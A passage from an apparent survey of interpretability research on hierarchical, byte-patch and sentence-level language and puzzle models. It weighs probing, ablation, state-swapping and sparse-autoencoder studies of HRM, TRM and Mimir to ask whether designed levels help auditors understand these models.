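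Pagnoni and colleagues give the example of the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", where only the "M" of the answer is hard to predict. But the bytes that are hard to predict are not always the ones that matter. *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute* tests Meta's one-billion-parameter BLT on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, with patches starting at 10% of bytes. A person dividing a calculation into meaningful parts would be unlikely to leave out the result, but the entropy rule started a patch at only 16% of the computed results. After an equals sign, the next byte is almost certainly a digit, so its entropy stays near or below the threshold, however much arithmetic it takes to find the right digit. Given the correct text up to each result, the model got 19.0% of the results exactly right. Moving the patch starts to the equals signs, with the same number of patches overall,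 raised this to 51.8%.

Timing causes another mismatch, because a model that generates text has to place each boundary before the text after it exists. Minixhofer and colleagues give the example of "flowerbed". A reader would keep the word whole or divide it after "flower", but a rule that can't use later text may detect the second word only when it reaches the "b", which produces the patch "flowerb".

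Spaces don't help in languages that don't put them between words, such as Chinese, where a boundary can even fall between the bytes of a single character. *The Right Byte First* (2026) judges boundaries in different scripts by whether they keep written characters whole, a much lower standard than matching words. *SOMBRERO* (2026) uses a measure that doesn't involve linguistic units at all, scoring H-Net's boundaries by how hard the first byte of each chunk is to predict. This is a sensible way to judge where the computation goes, but it doesn't provide evidence about meaning.

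#### Patches that ignore words

The scratchpad experiments of Zheng and colleagues showed that good performance doesn't require boundaries that people recognise. Even with fixed four-byte patches, the average score on the language benchmarks was 56.2%, slightly above the subword model's. Such patches would cut "Paris is in France" into "Pari", "s is", " in ", "Fran" and "ce". The flat byte model of Wang and colleagues has no designed level, but it still gathers information near the ends of words.

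In *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries*, Haltiuk (2026) hypothesizes that a byte-level model's boundaries and its language ability can be changed almost independently, and proposes two experiments to test this. If the hypothesis is right, an auditor will be able to infer even less from the boundaries about what the model has learned.

Patches match words fairly well in languages with spaces, and morphemes moderately well in Persian. There is no comparable evidence that they match propositions or plans. Even if a patch contains exactly the word "bank", its boundaries do not show whether its vector encodes a riverside, a lender or just the four letters.

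### Sentences as units of thought

Sentence-level models support premise 2 better, because people recognise sentences and SONAR's training pushes their vectors to represent meaning. But punctuation determines where a sentence ends, and a sentence doesn't always match one thought. "The applicant has a steady income, but the address is in a risky area, so we decline" contains two reasons and a decision. An auditor who wants to know which reason mattered would have to look inside the sentence's vector.

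Some thoughts also take more than one sentence to express. In "The trial failed in March. The company told its investors in June," the troubling part is the three-month delay, which neither sentence states. If the model represents the delay, that information is in how it combines the two sentence vectors, and decoding each vector separately would not reveal it. The Large Concept Model also splits long sentences, so some of its concepts are only parts of sentences.

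A predicted vector may not stand for a definite claim. SONAR-LLM can leave the vet's finding open until its decoder writes the sentence. The paragraph plans that the Large Concept Model's designers tried are closer to a unit of thought, but that abstraction came from a training target the designers supplied, not from the extra level alone.

### What known boundaries are good for

Designed levels may help an auditor even if they are not abstractions, because the auditor knows where to look when units have known boundaries. If each sentence has its own vector, an auditor who suspects that the third sentence influenced the seventh can replace the third vector and see whether the seventh sentence changes. In a flat transformer, the auditor would have to replace the vectors of every token in the sentence.

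In causal abstraction terms, the builders have supplied part of the partition. This leaves the auditor with much less searching to do, since the activations of even a small network can be grouped in an enormous number of ways. It also makes the auditor's results more credible, because an auditor who chooses which activations to test before the experiment can't keep searching until some group happens to fit.

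However, knowing where to look doesn't solve the problem with flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues used maps that work within one layer at a time, and could still match random networks to an algorithm. An auditor therefore has to limit the form of the map as well as its location. The boundaries between sentences are also clear only where the sentence vectors enter the coarse transformer. After a few attention layers, the seventh vector contains information from the third. Token vectors mix in the same way, although tokens also have exact boundaries.

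### Whether people find layered explanations easier

User studies can test whether people understand a level, but most have tested explanations rather than the networks themselves. *HiBRIDGE* cites a 2020 study of text classifiers in which people found hierarchical explanations more interpretable than flat ones. The robot in *HiBRIDGE* selects what to say in a group conversation, and to whom. The flat version of its network selects a combination such as "ask the whole group a follow-up question" in one step, while the hierarchical version selects separately whether to address one person or everyone, whether to start a topic or respond, and what kind of remark to make.

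Twenty people watched clips of the robot and read hierarchical and flat explanations of its choices side by side. They chose the hierarchical explanation in 45 of 80 comparisons and the flat one in 23. They liked both in seven and neither in five. The preference for hierarchical explanations was statistically significant ($p = 0.014$).

The other measures were less favourable. Hierarchical explanations averaged 3.59 on a standard satisfaction scale and flat ones 3.34, which was not a significant difference. Nor was the difference significant on the study's own questions, where the averages were 4.28 and 4.18, although the paper's abstract describes the hierarchical explanations as "rated as more helpful". Participants predicted the robot's next action about equally well with hierarchical explanations, flat explanations and no explanation. The researchers suggest that the prediction task may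 have been too hard, because several responses were often reasonable. Still, prediction is the measure closest to what an auditor needs, and a preference for one explanation over another is weak evidence of understanding.

The result would be hard to transfer to language models even if it were stronger. The participants never saw the network's activations. Instead, the researchers fitted decision trees to imitate the network's choices, and GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, turned the paths through those trees into prose. The robot's levels also had human meanings from the start, because each stage of the network learned to predict labels, such as "question" and "answer", that people had assigned in the training conversations. A patch vector or HRM's slow state has no such labels.

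## Whether the fast and slow states keep the roles their names suggest

Premise 3 is that each level keeps one role across tasks. Two-timescale networks are the best test of this, because their designers gave each state a role and other researchers have since altered the states to see what changes. If Wang and colleagues assigned the roles correctly, then on every task HRM's slow state, $z_H$, should hold the plan and its fast state, $z_L$, should hold the local detail.

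### The slow state as the current answer

In October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau offered a simpler reading, in which $z_H$ is the current answer in vector form and $z_L$ holds the intermediate work that improves it. To illustrate this, Jolicoeur-Martineau applied a trained network's output head to both states for one Sudoku. The slow state decoded to the solved grid, and the fast state decoded to a jumble in which some rows contained the same digit three times.

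*Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* (Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains these roles by how the model's parts are connected. The output head reads only the slow state, $z_H$, and the training loss depends only on the head's output. Training therefore pushes $z_H$ toward vectors that the head can decode as the correct answer. The fast state affects the loss only through the next value of $z_H$, so training doesn't push it to resemble an answer, and it can become a scratchpad.

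This account does not assume a planner. It also makes it less surprising that the slow state is readable, since an auditor decodes $z_H$ with a head that was trained to read that state. The last layer of a flat transformer is readable for the same reason.

Asadulaev and colleagues also give a way to measure what one round of work contributes to the answer. They decode the slow state before and after an update and compare the two sets of probabilities. If $\hat\pi(a)$ is the probability of digit $a$ in a cell before the update and $\pi^+(a)$ is its probability afterwards, the digit's score is

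$$A(a) = \log \pi^+(a) - \log \hat\pi(a).$$

If the probability of a 7 rises from 0.2 to 0.6, its score is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. Giving the update slightly more weight lowers the loss exactly when the correct digit's score is above the average of all the digits' scores, weighted by their current probabilities. An auditor could use these scores to see which digits an update favoured without decoding the scratchpad, but the scores would not show why it favoured them.

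*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* suggests that the slow state mainly discourages memorising. This is compatible with Jolicoeur-Martineau's reading that the slow state holds the answer, since a state can do that and also make training more stable. Neither reading requires the slow state to contain a plan.

### What the number of dimensions can show

The original HRM paper's main evidence for different roles is that, after training on Sudoku, the slow state's activity spread over about three times as many directions as the fast state's, as measured by the participation ratio. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of puzzles in the analysis from 10 to 100, the slow state's ratio rose while the fast state's stayed about the same. In an untrained copy, neither ratio rose.

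Training clearly makes the two states different, but the participation ratio can't show whether the slow state holds a plan, because a slow state that merely held the current answer would probably produce the same pattern. Different Sudokus have different solutions, so vectors that encode the solutions should spread over more directions as the number of puzzles grows. The intermediate work, such as checking a row for repeated digits, may be much the same in every puzzle.

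### How far a disturbance spreads

In May 2026, Miyanishi and Morimura tested the idea that the slow state handles the whole puzzle and the fast state handles local detail. They added random noise to the vector for one cell and measured how much the vectors for all the cells then changed. Their measure, interaction locality, is the share of the total change that stays in the disturbed cell's neighbourhood:

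$$L(v) = \frac{\sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \lVert z^{\text{disturbed}}[u] - z^{\text{clean}}[u] \rVert}{\sum_{u} \lVert z^{\text{disturbed}}[u] - z^{\text{clean}}[u] \rVert}.$$

Here $v$ is the disturbed cell, $u$ runs over the cells, and $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the neighbourhood of $v$, which includes $v$ itself. In a maze, the neighbourhood contains the cells at most one step away along the path. In a Sudoku, it is the three-by-three box, and in ARC-AGI it is the connected object of one colour.

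Consider a small Sudoku with four boxes of four cells. Suppose that disturbing the top-left cell changes the 16 vectors by these invented amounts:

$$\begin{array}{cc|cc} 4 & 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ \hline 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{array}$$

The changes add up to 12, and 9 of that total is in the top-left box, so the locality is 0.75. If the changes had spread evenly over the grid, the locality would be 4/16, or 0.25, which is the chance level.

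If the slow state handled the whole puzzle, a disturbance there should spread widely, and one in the fast state should stay close to its source. Miyanishi and Morimura measured how local the changes in each state were in HRM and TRM on three tasks, using 30 to 50 examples for each pair of model and task. In all six pairs, the slow state's changes were at least as local as the fast state's. The difference was greatest for TRM on mazes, where the locality score was 0.580 for the slow state and 0.032 for the fast state, close to the chance level of 0.026. For HRM on Sudoku, the two states were effectively tied, at 0.374 for the slow state and 0.371 for the fast state.

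These figures cover changes within one cycle. Over several cycles, local updates can still carry information from one end of a corridor to the other. Suppose a corridor consists of cells A, B, C and D, and disturbing A changes only A and B in the first cycle. The change in B can then affect C in the second cycle, and the change in C can affect D in the third.

| TRM's slow state | Chance level | Locality within a cycle | Locality across cycles |
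|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 0.026 | 0.580 | 0.039 |
| Sudoku | 0.111 | 0.193 | 0.210 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.314 | 0.754 | 0.434 |

On mazes, a disturbance that stays mostly local within a cycle spreads almost evenly across the path when it reaches the slow state of another cycle. It also spreads on ARC-AGI, but not on Sudoku. Miyanishi and Morimura caution that a low score can mean the signal is too diluted to have much effect, rather than that it has broad influence, so they also checked how strongly each disturbance affected the prediction for its own cell.

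Some of their other results fit the designers' description better. They computed how each vector responds to extremely small changes in the others and what share of that response comes from the same position. HRM's fast state was more local than its slow state on mazes (0.331 against 0.225) and Sudoku (0.289 against 0.205), and the two were nearly equal on ARC-AGI. Miyanishi and Morimura give more weight to the noise experiments because larger disturbances are closer to a real change in the computation. That is reasonable, but the ordering of HRM's two states still depends on the size of the disturbance and on the measure.

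The Sudoku scores also need care because they count the disturbed cell as part of its own neighbourhood. In a separate analysis, Miyanishi and Morimura left that cell out and sorted the other effects by whether the affected cell was in the same box, row or column. The proportion in each group was close to chance. Much of the apparent locality on Sudoku may therefore come from the change in the disturbed cell itself rather than a special connection to the rest of its box.

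Even a clear result would show only how far changes spread, not what they represent. A network could store a complete route by marking each maze cell as on or off the path, and it could then revise that global plan locally by changing one mark. The experiments are therefore evidence against the simple view that the slow state changes globally and the fast state locally, but they don't rule out a plan in the slow state.

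### Removing, freezing and swapping whole states

Rodrigues and Kang tested the roles more directly by intervening on whole states. They used Sapient's released HRM networks for Sudoku and mazes, without retraining them. They turned off learned halting so that every puzzle ran for all 16 segments, numbered 0 to 15. They left out ARC-AGI because its tasks vary so much that the effects would be hard to interpret.

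They used four interventions: setting a state to zero in one or all segments, freezing it from a chosen segment onward, moving it between segments of the same puzzle, and replacing it with the corresponding state from a different puzzle, called the donor.

For Sudoku, Rodrigues and Kang counted correctly filled cells. In mazes, most cells are walls or floor that the network only has to copy, and setting either state to zero in every segment changed the share of correct cells by less than one percentage point. For mazes, they therefore counted how often the output contained a valid path from start to goal. The table gives changes in percentage points.

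| Intervention | Sudoku, correct cells | Mazes, valid paths |
|---|---|---|
| Slow state set to zero in every segment | −19.3 | −32.5 |
| Fast state set to zero in every segment | −19.3 | −8.5 |
| Slow state set to zero in the last segment only | −26.0 | −38.5 |
| Fast state set to zero in any one segment | −1.0 at most | −4.5 at most |
| Slow state from a donor in segment 4 | −60.6 | −0.8 |
| Fast state from a donor in segment 4 | −2.3 | −43.2 |
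| Slow state from a donor in the last segment | −66.7 | −26 |

Without intervention, the network filled 78–82% of Sudoku cells correctly and found valid paths in 92–94% of mazes, depending on the set of puzzles.

#### Sudoku

On Sudoku, the slow state holds the solution. Replacing it with a donor's slow state in the last segment lowers the share of correct cells from 78.3% to 11.6%. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in about 11.1% of cells, so hardly anything of the original solution remains. Replacing the fast state with a donor's makes almost no difference.

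The results of the other interventions are consistent with this. Freezing the slow state near the start lowers accuracy by 9.1 points, but freezing it from segment 4 lowers accuracy by only 2.0, because most of the answer has formed by then. Freezing the fast state at any point has almost no effect. When Rodrigues and Kang moved a slow state from a later segment into segment 2, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 0.8 points, and when they moved one from segment 10 into the last three segments, accuracy fell slightly. Later slow states therefore contain somewhat better answers.

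However, the network does need the fast state. Setting it to zero in every segment lowers accuracy exactly as much as doing the same to the slow state. In both cases about 62% of cells remain correct, about the same as for the transformer that Rodrigues and Kang ran only once. Removing either state therefore appears to eliminate most of what the network gains from repetition. The network can rebuild the fast state after a single interruption, as one would expect of a scratchpad.

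#### Mazes

The roles are different on mazes. Replacing the fast state with a donor's lowers the rate of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from segment 4 onward, so the model finds a valid path for fewer than half of the mazes. Replacing the slow state with a donor's has little effect until the last segment, when it lowers the rate by 26 points. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the fast state holds the route during the computation, while the slow state matters most when the output head reads it.

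Setting the fast state to zero in one segment lowers the score by at most 4.5 points, while replacing it with a donor's lowers the score by about ten times as much. This is probably because a state of zeros contains no route, so the network can work one out again from the maze and the slow state, whereas a donor's state contains a route for the wrong maze, which the network keeps using. The swap shows that the fast state can determine the route, even though the network doesn't need an unbroken record of it there. An auditor who had only set states to zero would have concluded that the slow state carries the route.

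Freezing either state has little effect on maze results because the network finds most of its valid paths by the second segment. The share of outputs that contain a valid path rises from 24.7% after the first segment to 88.7% after the second, then levels off near 93%. On Sudoku, by contrast, the answer improves over many segments.

#### What the difference means for premise 3

The wiring lets us correctly predict that the slow state will matter at the end on both tasks, because the output head reads only that state. But the wiring doesn't determine which state holds the answer before then. An auditor who learned from Sudoku that the slow state holds the developing solution, and then inspected only that state on mazes, would have missed the fast state, where a swap can redirect the route. Probes would not have revealed the mistake, because they can decode path information from both states.

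Premise 3 therefore fails for HRM on the two tasks that Rodrigues and Kang tested this way. However, they tested only one network for each task, and the two were trained separately, so the difference in roles could be partly due to chance in training. Repeating the tests on several networks trained on the same puzzles would show whether it is. If the roles also varied between those networks, an auditor would have to identify them again after every training run.

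### How many fast and slow runs a language model needs

All these results come from puzzle networks. The most informative test on text comes from Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, who took the trained Mimir model and changed how often its two modules run. They had noticed that every run of the fast or slow module altered the residual stream in a similar way. This could have meant that all the runs were interchangeable refinement steps, and the model should then tolerate a few more or fewer runs of either module.

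The weights of Mimir's first version stayed fixed, and only the schedule varied. The last column gives scores on correcting errors in Danish sentences.

| Schedule (L = fast, H = slow) | MMLU, % | GSM8K, % | Danish correction, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHLH | 38.6 | 46.6 | 65.6 |
| LLHLLH | 54.0 | 81.1 | 84.6 |
| LLLHLLLH (as trained) | 59.1 | 86.7 | 85.9 |
| LLLLHLLLLH | 58.7 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
| LLLLLHLLLLLH | 59.3 | 84.4 | 80.4 |
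| LLLH | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLLHLLLHLLLH | 52.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

With two slow runs, the model works under every schedule, although it does much worse with only one fast run before each slow one. With one slow run, it fails completely. With three, it still answers many multiple-choice questions correctly but can hardly write a usable answer. On GSM8K's math problems, 99.3% of its outputs contained no answer that the scoring program could read. An auditor who tested only multiple-choice questions would have greatly underestimated the damage.

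The total number of runs can't explain the difference, because LHLH and LLLH both have four runs but only LHLH produces usable answers. The two schedules with twelve runs differ just as sharply on the tasks that require writing.

These results show that Mimir depends on the exact number of slow runs and tolerates more variation in the number of fast ones. They do not show what the slow state contains. In training, the output head always read a slow state that had been updated twice. One update more or fewer may leave the vectors in a form that the head can't use, whether they represent a plan, an answer or the wording of the next phrase. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues likewise conclude only that this model is specialised to the number of slow runs in its training, not that the design requires two.

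Mimir also shows that the names mean different things in different designs. In Mimir, as in HRM-Text, the text enters through the slow state and the output comes from it, whereas HRM's slow state doesn't have both roles.

### Whether two separate states still help an auditor

Despite these varying roles, Rodrigues and Kang see the hierarchy as an "inductive bias for interpretability", a design choice that steers training toward a network that is easier to interpret. They think so because researchers can alter HRM's two states one at a time, with different effects.

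The experiments give this some support. On Sudoku, replacing the fast state leaves the answer almost intact, while replacing the slow state destroys the answer. The builders fixed the boundary between the states, so an auditor only has to find out what each state does in a given network. A few hundred such replacements would be enough for a first check.

Changes in the slow state can also indicate that HRM is failing a Sudoku puzzle. Rodrigues and Kang tracked the state through 93 puzzles that HRM solved and 107 that it failed. The size of each change fell from about 3.0 to 0.09 in the solved puzzles, but the state kept moving in the failed ones. An auditor could watch for this continued movement without knowing what the state represents.

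Rodrigues and Kang did not test whether the hierarchy makes HRM easier to interpret than a network without one. They trained two flat recurrent networks but compared them with HRM only on accuracy. They did not set those networks' single states to zero, freeze them or swap them between puzzles. A state from another puzzle might rewrite a flat network's answer just as thoroughly, and a flat network's state might also settle when the network solves a puzzle. A single state would not let an auditor alter the answer and the scratchpad separately, at least without first finding directions in the activations that distinguish them. Rodrigues and Kang did not measure how much harder that would be than in HRM.

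Researchers have successfully used interventions on a recurrent transformer without fast and slow states. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a two-layer network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The researchers identified what its components did by changing parts of the input and tracing the effects on the activations. They found that the network represents the sum with waves of different frequencies, which suit arithmetic that wraps around. No one has described an algorithm in HRM in this much detail. However, the task was much simpler than HRM's, and training supervised the network's intermediate states, which may have made them easier to interpret.

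## Whether readable information is the information the model uses

Premise 4 is that the information an auditor can read at a level is the information that drives the output. Replacing HRM's whole slow state can rewrite a Sudoku answer, so the state as a whole matters. But for Sudoku that state contains 81 × 512 = 41,472 numbers. An auditor needs to identify something smaller in it, such as a record that two cells in a row hold the same digit, and needs evidence that the network acts on that record.

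### How information can be readable but unused

Suppose a bank's model reduces each loan application to two numbers, $z = (z_1, z_2)$. The first is 2 if the applicant lives in a risky area and −2 if not. The second measures the applicant's ability to repay. The model approves the loan when $3z_2$ is above zero. A probe can read the area perfectly from $z_1$, although the area has no influence on the decision. Real networks can easily contain such unused information, since details of the input may stay in the activations even if no later layer uses them.

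To find out whether a probe's direction matters, a researcher can remove it and run the rest of the network. If $w$ is a vector of length 1 along that direction, the operation is

$$z \leftarrow z - (z \cdot w)\,w .$$

In the example, $w = (1, 0)$, so for an applicant with $z = (2, 1)$, the product $z \cdot w$ is 2 and the new vector is $(0, 1)$. The score $3z_2$ is still 3, and the model still approves. If the model had computed $3z_2 - 2z_1$ instead, the change would have raised the score from −1 to 3 and turned a refusal into an approval.

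When researchers remove a direction, an unchanged output is weaker evidence than a changed one. If the model stored two copies of the area and refused whenever either was positive, removing one copy would not change the output, even though the refusal depended on the area. Removing any direction can also make the model perform somewhat worse, so researchers compare the effect with that of removing random directions.

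### Probes on HRM

Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes on both of HRM's states to predict whether a Sudoku cell's digit also appeared elsewhere in its row, column or box. After the last segment of a run, the probes were about 88% accurate, up from about 74% for the slow state after the first segment. Probes on the fast state were as accurate as those on the slow state. But removing the directions the probes used changed the model's answers very little, and no more than removing random directions did. The maze network gave the same result.

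Rodrigues and Kang conclude that a probe shows what information is available, not what the network depends on. This conclusion is sound. Some of the probes are also less impressive than their accuracies suggest. HRM fills about 80% of Sudoku cells correctly, so a probe that always answered "correct", regardless of the activations, would be right about 80% of the time. The last column below gives the estimated accuracy of such constant guesses, based on HRM's success rates and the length of the maze routes.

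| Property, after the last segment | Slow state, % | Fast state, % | Constant guess, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku digit repeated in its row | 88.3 | 88.2 | unknown |
| Sudoku cell filled correctly | 82.5 | 83.3 | about 80 |
| Maze output contains a valid path | 95.7 | 92.1 | about 93 |
| Maze solved exactly | 77.5 | 75.8 | about 75 |
| Maze cell lies on the shortest path | 98.8 | 98.9 | 88 at most |

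The probes for individual maze cells read some information from the states. The probes for whether the answer is right barely beat a constant guess, and those for repeated digits may have a similar problem, since most digits in a mostly correct grid are not repeated. For these two properties, the gap between what is readable and what the network uses may partly come from overestimating what is readable.

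The directions are also hard to label. The probes for rows, columns and boxes found almost the same direction (cosine similarity about 0.95), and the probe for correct cells pointed partly the opposite way. They may all be detecting a general sign that something is wrong with a cell. If so, an auditor who relied on the row probe's name would report more specific reasoning than the activations support.

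Probe directions can pass a causal test in other networks. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a flat transformer to write out Sudoku solutions one placement at a time. In the middle layers, their probes identified without error which digits each row, column and box already contained. At 300 positions where the model was about to place a digit, they then changed the activations along three probe directions to make that digit appear already present in the cell's row, column and box. The model's top prediction changed in 99% of cases. When they made the change in layer 3 or 4, about three quarters of the new predictions were still legal moves.

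This result shows what a successful audit would look like. The auditor predicts which move the network will abandon, changes a few named quantities, and is right nearly every time. No one has reported this for a named quantity inside HRM's states, but that doesn't establish that flat networks are easier to audit than HRM, because the studies differed in two ways. Kniazev and Fijalkow set three directions to a new, meaningful value, while Rodrigues and Kang deleted directions, which disrupts the network less if it has other copies of the information. The flat model also learned from written solving steps, whereas HRM's training data contained only puzzles and answers.

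### Sparse autoencoder features

The properties that researchers think of may not be the ones the network uses, so Rodrigues and Kang also used a sparse autoencoder to find features. It represented HRM's activations as 2,048 features. They set some of these to zero, converted the rest back into a state and let the network continue from it. If the computation depended on only a few features, removing the 50 most active ones should have done more damage than removing 50 at random.

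The table gives the change in percentage points, measured by correct cells for Sudoku and ARC-AGI-2 and by valid paths for mazes.

| Task and number of features removed | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 16 | −3.08 | −2.13 |
| Sudoku, 32 | −12.12 | −12.37 |
| Sudoku, 50 | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Sudoku, 64 | −3.92 | −4.44 |
| Mazes, 50 | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2, 50 | +1.27 | +1.28 |

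Only the 16 most active features did significantly more damage than random ones. None of the features corresponded neatly to a human concept. The one most correlated with repeated digits in a box (0.41) was correlated almost as strongly with another property (0.40).

HRM's one-step gradient could have caused this result, because it gives the network no direct training signal about its earlier module runs. To check, Rodrigues and Kang trained two networks from scratch on the same Sudoku data, one with the one-step gradient and one with full backpropagation through time, which sends gradients through every module run in a segment (though not from one segment to the next). With the one-step gradient, removing the top 50 features lowered performance by 1.59 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 1.37. With full backpropagation, the drops were 29.64 and 29.63 points.

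Rodrigues and Kang infer that HRM spreads its computation over its whole state, but there is a less interesting explanation. Of the 2,048 features in their dictionary, 704 were never active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time. Unless they drew only from the active features, about 44 of any 50 random features would be rarely or never active. Removing those should be nearly harmless, yet removing 50 random features did as much harm as removing the 50 most active ones.

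The most likely common cause is the autoencoder itself, which copies the state imperfectly, while the baseline runs did not pass through it. This would also explain why the two losses under full backpropagation differ by only 0.01 points, and why both removals slightly improved the ARC-AGI-2 results. A run that passes the state through the autoencoder with every feature kept would show how much of the damage comes from copying. Without that figure, an auditor can't tell from the experiment whether HRM's computation is spread out or whether this dictionary is a poor tool for finding it.

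Rodrigues and Kang acknowledge other limits. The check with full backpropagation covers only Sudoku, and its effects are not comparable in size with those in the released network. They treat the ARC-AGI-2 results only as evidence about what the states contain. All the results come from one 27-million-parameter design. They suggest ranking features by their effect on the output instead of by activity, which seems a better way to look for causes.

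### Whether HRM refines its answer or guesses

When HRM solves a Sudoku, its most readable information is the partial answer that the output head decodes from the slow state after each segment. If the network builds its final answer from these partial answers, an auditor who reads them is following its reasoning. If it instead drops one answer and jumps to another, the earlier answers explain little about the final one.

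Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as gradually refining a solution while taking account of the puzzle's constraints. Ren and Liu argued in January 2026 that HRM is closer to guessing. They found that the error falls smoothly from segment to segment when averaged over many Sudokus. On a single puzzle, it usually drops quickly at first and then stays almost level for many segments. If it then reaches zero, it usually does so suddenly.

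Average error can fall gradually even if the network solves each puzzle suddenly. Suppose four puzzles each have an error of 10 until they are solved, one each in segments 2, 4, 6 and 8. The average falls from 10 to 7.5, 5, 2.5 and 0, although each puzzle's error is always either 10 or 0. Much of the evidence for refinement consists of averages like this one. For example, moving a later slow state into an earlier segment slightly raises average accuracy, but this would happen whether the network refines its answers gradually or solves puzzles suddenly, because it has solved more of the puzzles by the later segment.

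#### False fixed points

Ren and Liu tracked the model's state as it worked on individual puzzles. In some runs the state reached the solution almost at once, while in others it stayed in one region before jumping to the solution. In some failed runs the state never settled. In others it reached a false fixed point, where the state stops changing although the answer is wrong.

To understand what holds a state there, they counted the conflicts in the decoded grid:

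$$E(\hat y) = \sum_{u}\sum_{d=1}^{9} \max(0,\; n_{d,u} - 1),$$

where $u$ runs over the rows, columns and boxes and $n_{d,u}$ is the number of times digit $d$ appears in $u$. A legal grid scores 0. Changing one 7 in it to an 8 gives a score of 3, because the row, the column and the box now each contain two 8s. In the example they mapped, the false fixed point was a shallow minimum of this score. On the straight line from there to the correct state, the number of conflicts first rose slightly and then fell to zero.

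Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises this quantity. The probe results are a further reason for caution, because removing the directions for repeated digits had so little effect. However, the network could recompute the conflicts from the digits on every pass.

The failures on puzzles with a single blank cell are consistent with this. HRM's training puzzles were all very hard, so the network had little training on nearly complete grids. The design also doesn't force the network to keep the given digits, and it sometimes overwrites them.

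#### More attempts

If HRM is guessing, more guesses should improve its results. Ren and Liu gave the network nine versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, and ran ten checkpoints saved at different points in training. They discarded the runs that the halting head did not stop in time and took a majority vote among the rest.

| Sudoku-Extreme, % solved | One run | Ten saved networks | Nine relabelled puzzles | Both |
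|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training puzzles | 55.0 | 64.2 | 73.2 | 85.4 |
| With easier copies added | 59.9 | 79.3 | 78.4 | 96.9 |

Relabelling a Sudoku's digits doesn't change its logic, so the 18-point gain from relabelling alone shows that HRM's success depends heavily on details that should be irrelevant. Ren and Liu argue that careful reasoning would benefit less from repeated attempts, but a method that refines an answer can also reach a dead end and benefit from a fresh start. The gains are therefore good evidence that HRM is sensitive to its starting conditions, but weaker evidence that it makes no progress between jumps.

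Later designers have tried to remove the traps. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, added training losses that push the state toward a stable resting point, and their 5-million-parameter network solved 93.7% of Sudoku-Extreme. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* describes a method that reached 97% by running several networks and taking the answer of whichever halts first.

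#### What would decide between the two accounts

It helps to line up the puzzles by when each is solved, as Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) did for TRM in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*. They ran two trained versions of TRM on 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 segments instead of 16. The share solved at some point rose from 59.2% to 87.5% in the version with attention and from 74.4% to 91.9% in the version without it. In both versions, more than two thirds of the apparent failures at 16 segments were runs that had not finished.

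In the version with attention, on puzzles solved late, the model's slow state changed by a roughly constant amount per segment until the solution appeared. The typical change was about 24% of the state's size just before the solution and 88% in the solving segment. For 99.3% of these puzzles, the change in the solving segment was the largest in the slow state up to that point. The fast state did not jump consistently in this way. Once solved, almost all puzzles stayed solved.

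These results support Ren and Liu's description of a sudden jump, at least for TRM, but they count against the idea that most failed runs are stuck for good, because the unsolved runs kept moving. Rodrigues and Kang saw the same continued movement when HRM failed.

Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, offer an explanation that fits this better. They propose that a run slows down when its state passes close to a saddle point, which draws the state in from most directions but lets it escape along a few. States near a saddle decoded to almost correct grids with repeated digits in Sudoku, and to dead ends in mazes. They studied TRM and three other recurrent networks, not HRM, so HRM's false fixed points may be a different phenomenon. They also found that a tiny change in the starting state could lengthen a run by orders of magnitude, so an auditor's account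 of one run on a hard puzzle might not hold for a nearly identical run.

A jump in the answer could still be the last step of gradual progress that the output head can't decode. A direct test would add a little noise to HRM's state early in one run and just before the jump in another run on the same puzzle, then count how many more segments each run needs to solve it. The run disturbed later should still finish sooner if HRM accumulates progress, but should have little advantage if HRM guesses. The noise is necessary because HRM is deterministic, so restarting it from an unchanged state would replay the same run. Krishna and colleagues disturbed TRM's unfinished states and found that the runs drifted far from their original course, but they measured the distance between runs, not how soon the disturbed runs solved the puzzle.

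### Reading a language model halfway

On text, the best evidence about intermediate states is the logit-lens analysis of HRM-Text, whose decoded prediction kept changing until late layers while those of the ordinary and looped transformers settled early. Wang and colleagues measured the difference between a layer's decoded probabilities $p$ and the final ones $q$ by their KL divergence:

$$D = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} .$$

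The divergence is 0 when the two distributions match. If a middle layer gives "Paris" and "Lyon" probabilities of 0.5 each and the final output gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.5 nats.

HRM-Text's late changes are mostly a drawback for an auditor. A readout from the middle of the flat models already resembles the final prediction, but one from the middle of HRM-Text may show a token that the model does not end up predicting. By the time the readout is reliable, little of the computation is left to observe.

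A large divergence may also occur because the model has already computed its final token but stores it in a form the output head can't decode. The puzzle-solving HRM learns to produce a readable answer after every segment because training scores each one, whereas HRM-Text's training scores only the final slow state. Mimir fails to produce usable answers after a single slow run, as would be expected if the head can't read the state at that point. Probes trained separately for each layer could show whether the layer already encodes the final token, and patching could then show whether later layers use it.

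### Patch and sentence-level models

No published study appears to probe the coarse stream of byte-to-patch or sentence-level models, look for features in it, or patch its activations to find out what drives the output. The closest work is Edman and Fraser's on byte-level attention, which compares networks trained with different layouts. That comparison shows which components a model needs to learn a skill, but not what any activation in a trained model represents.

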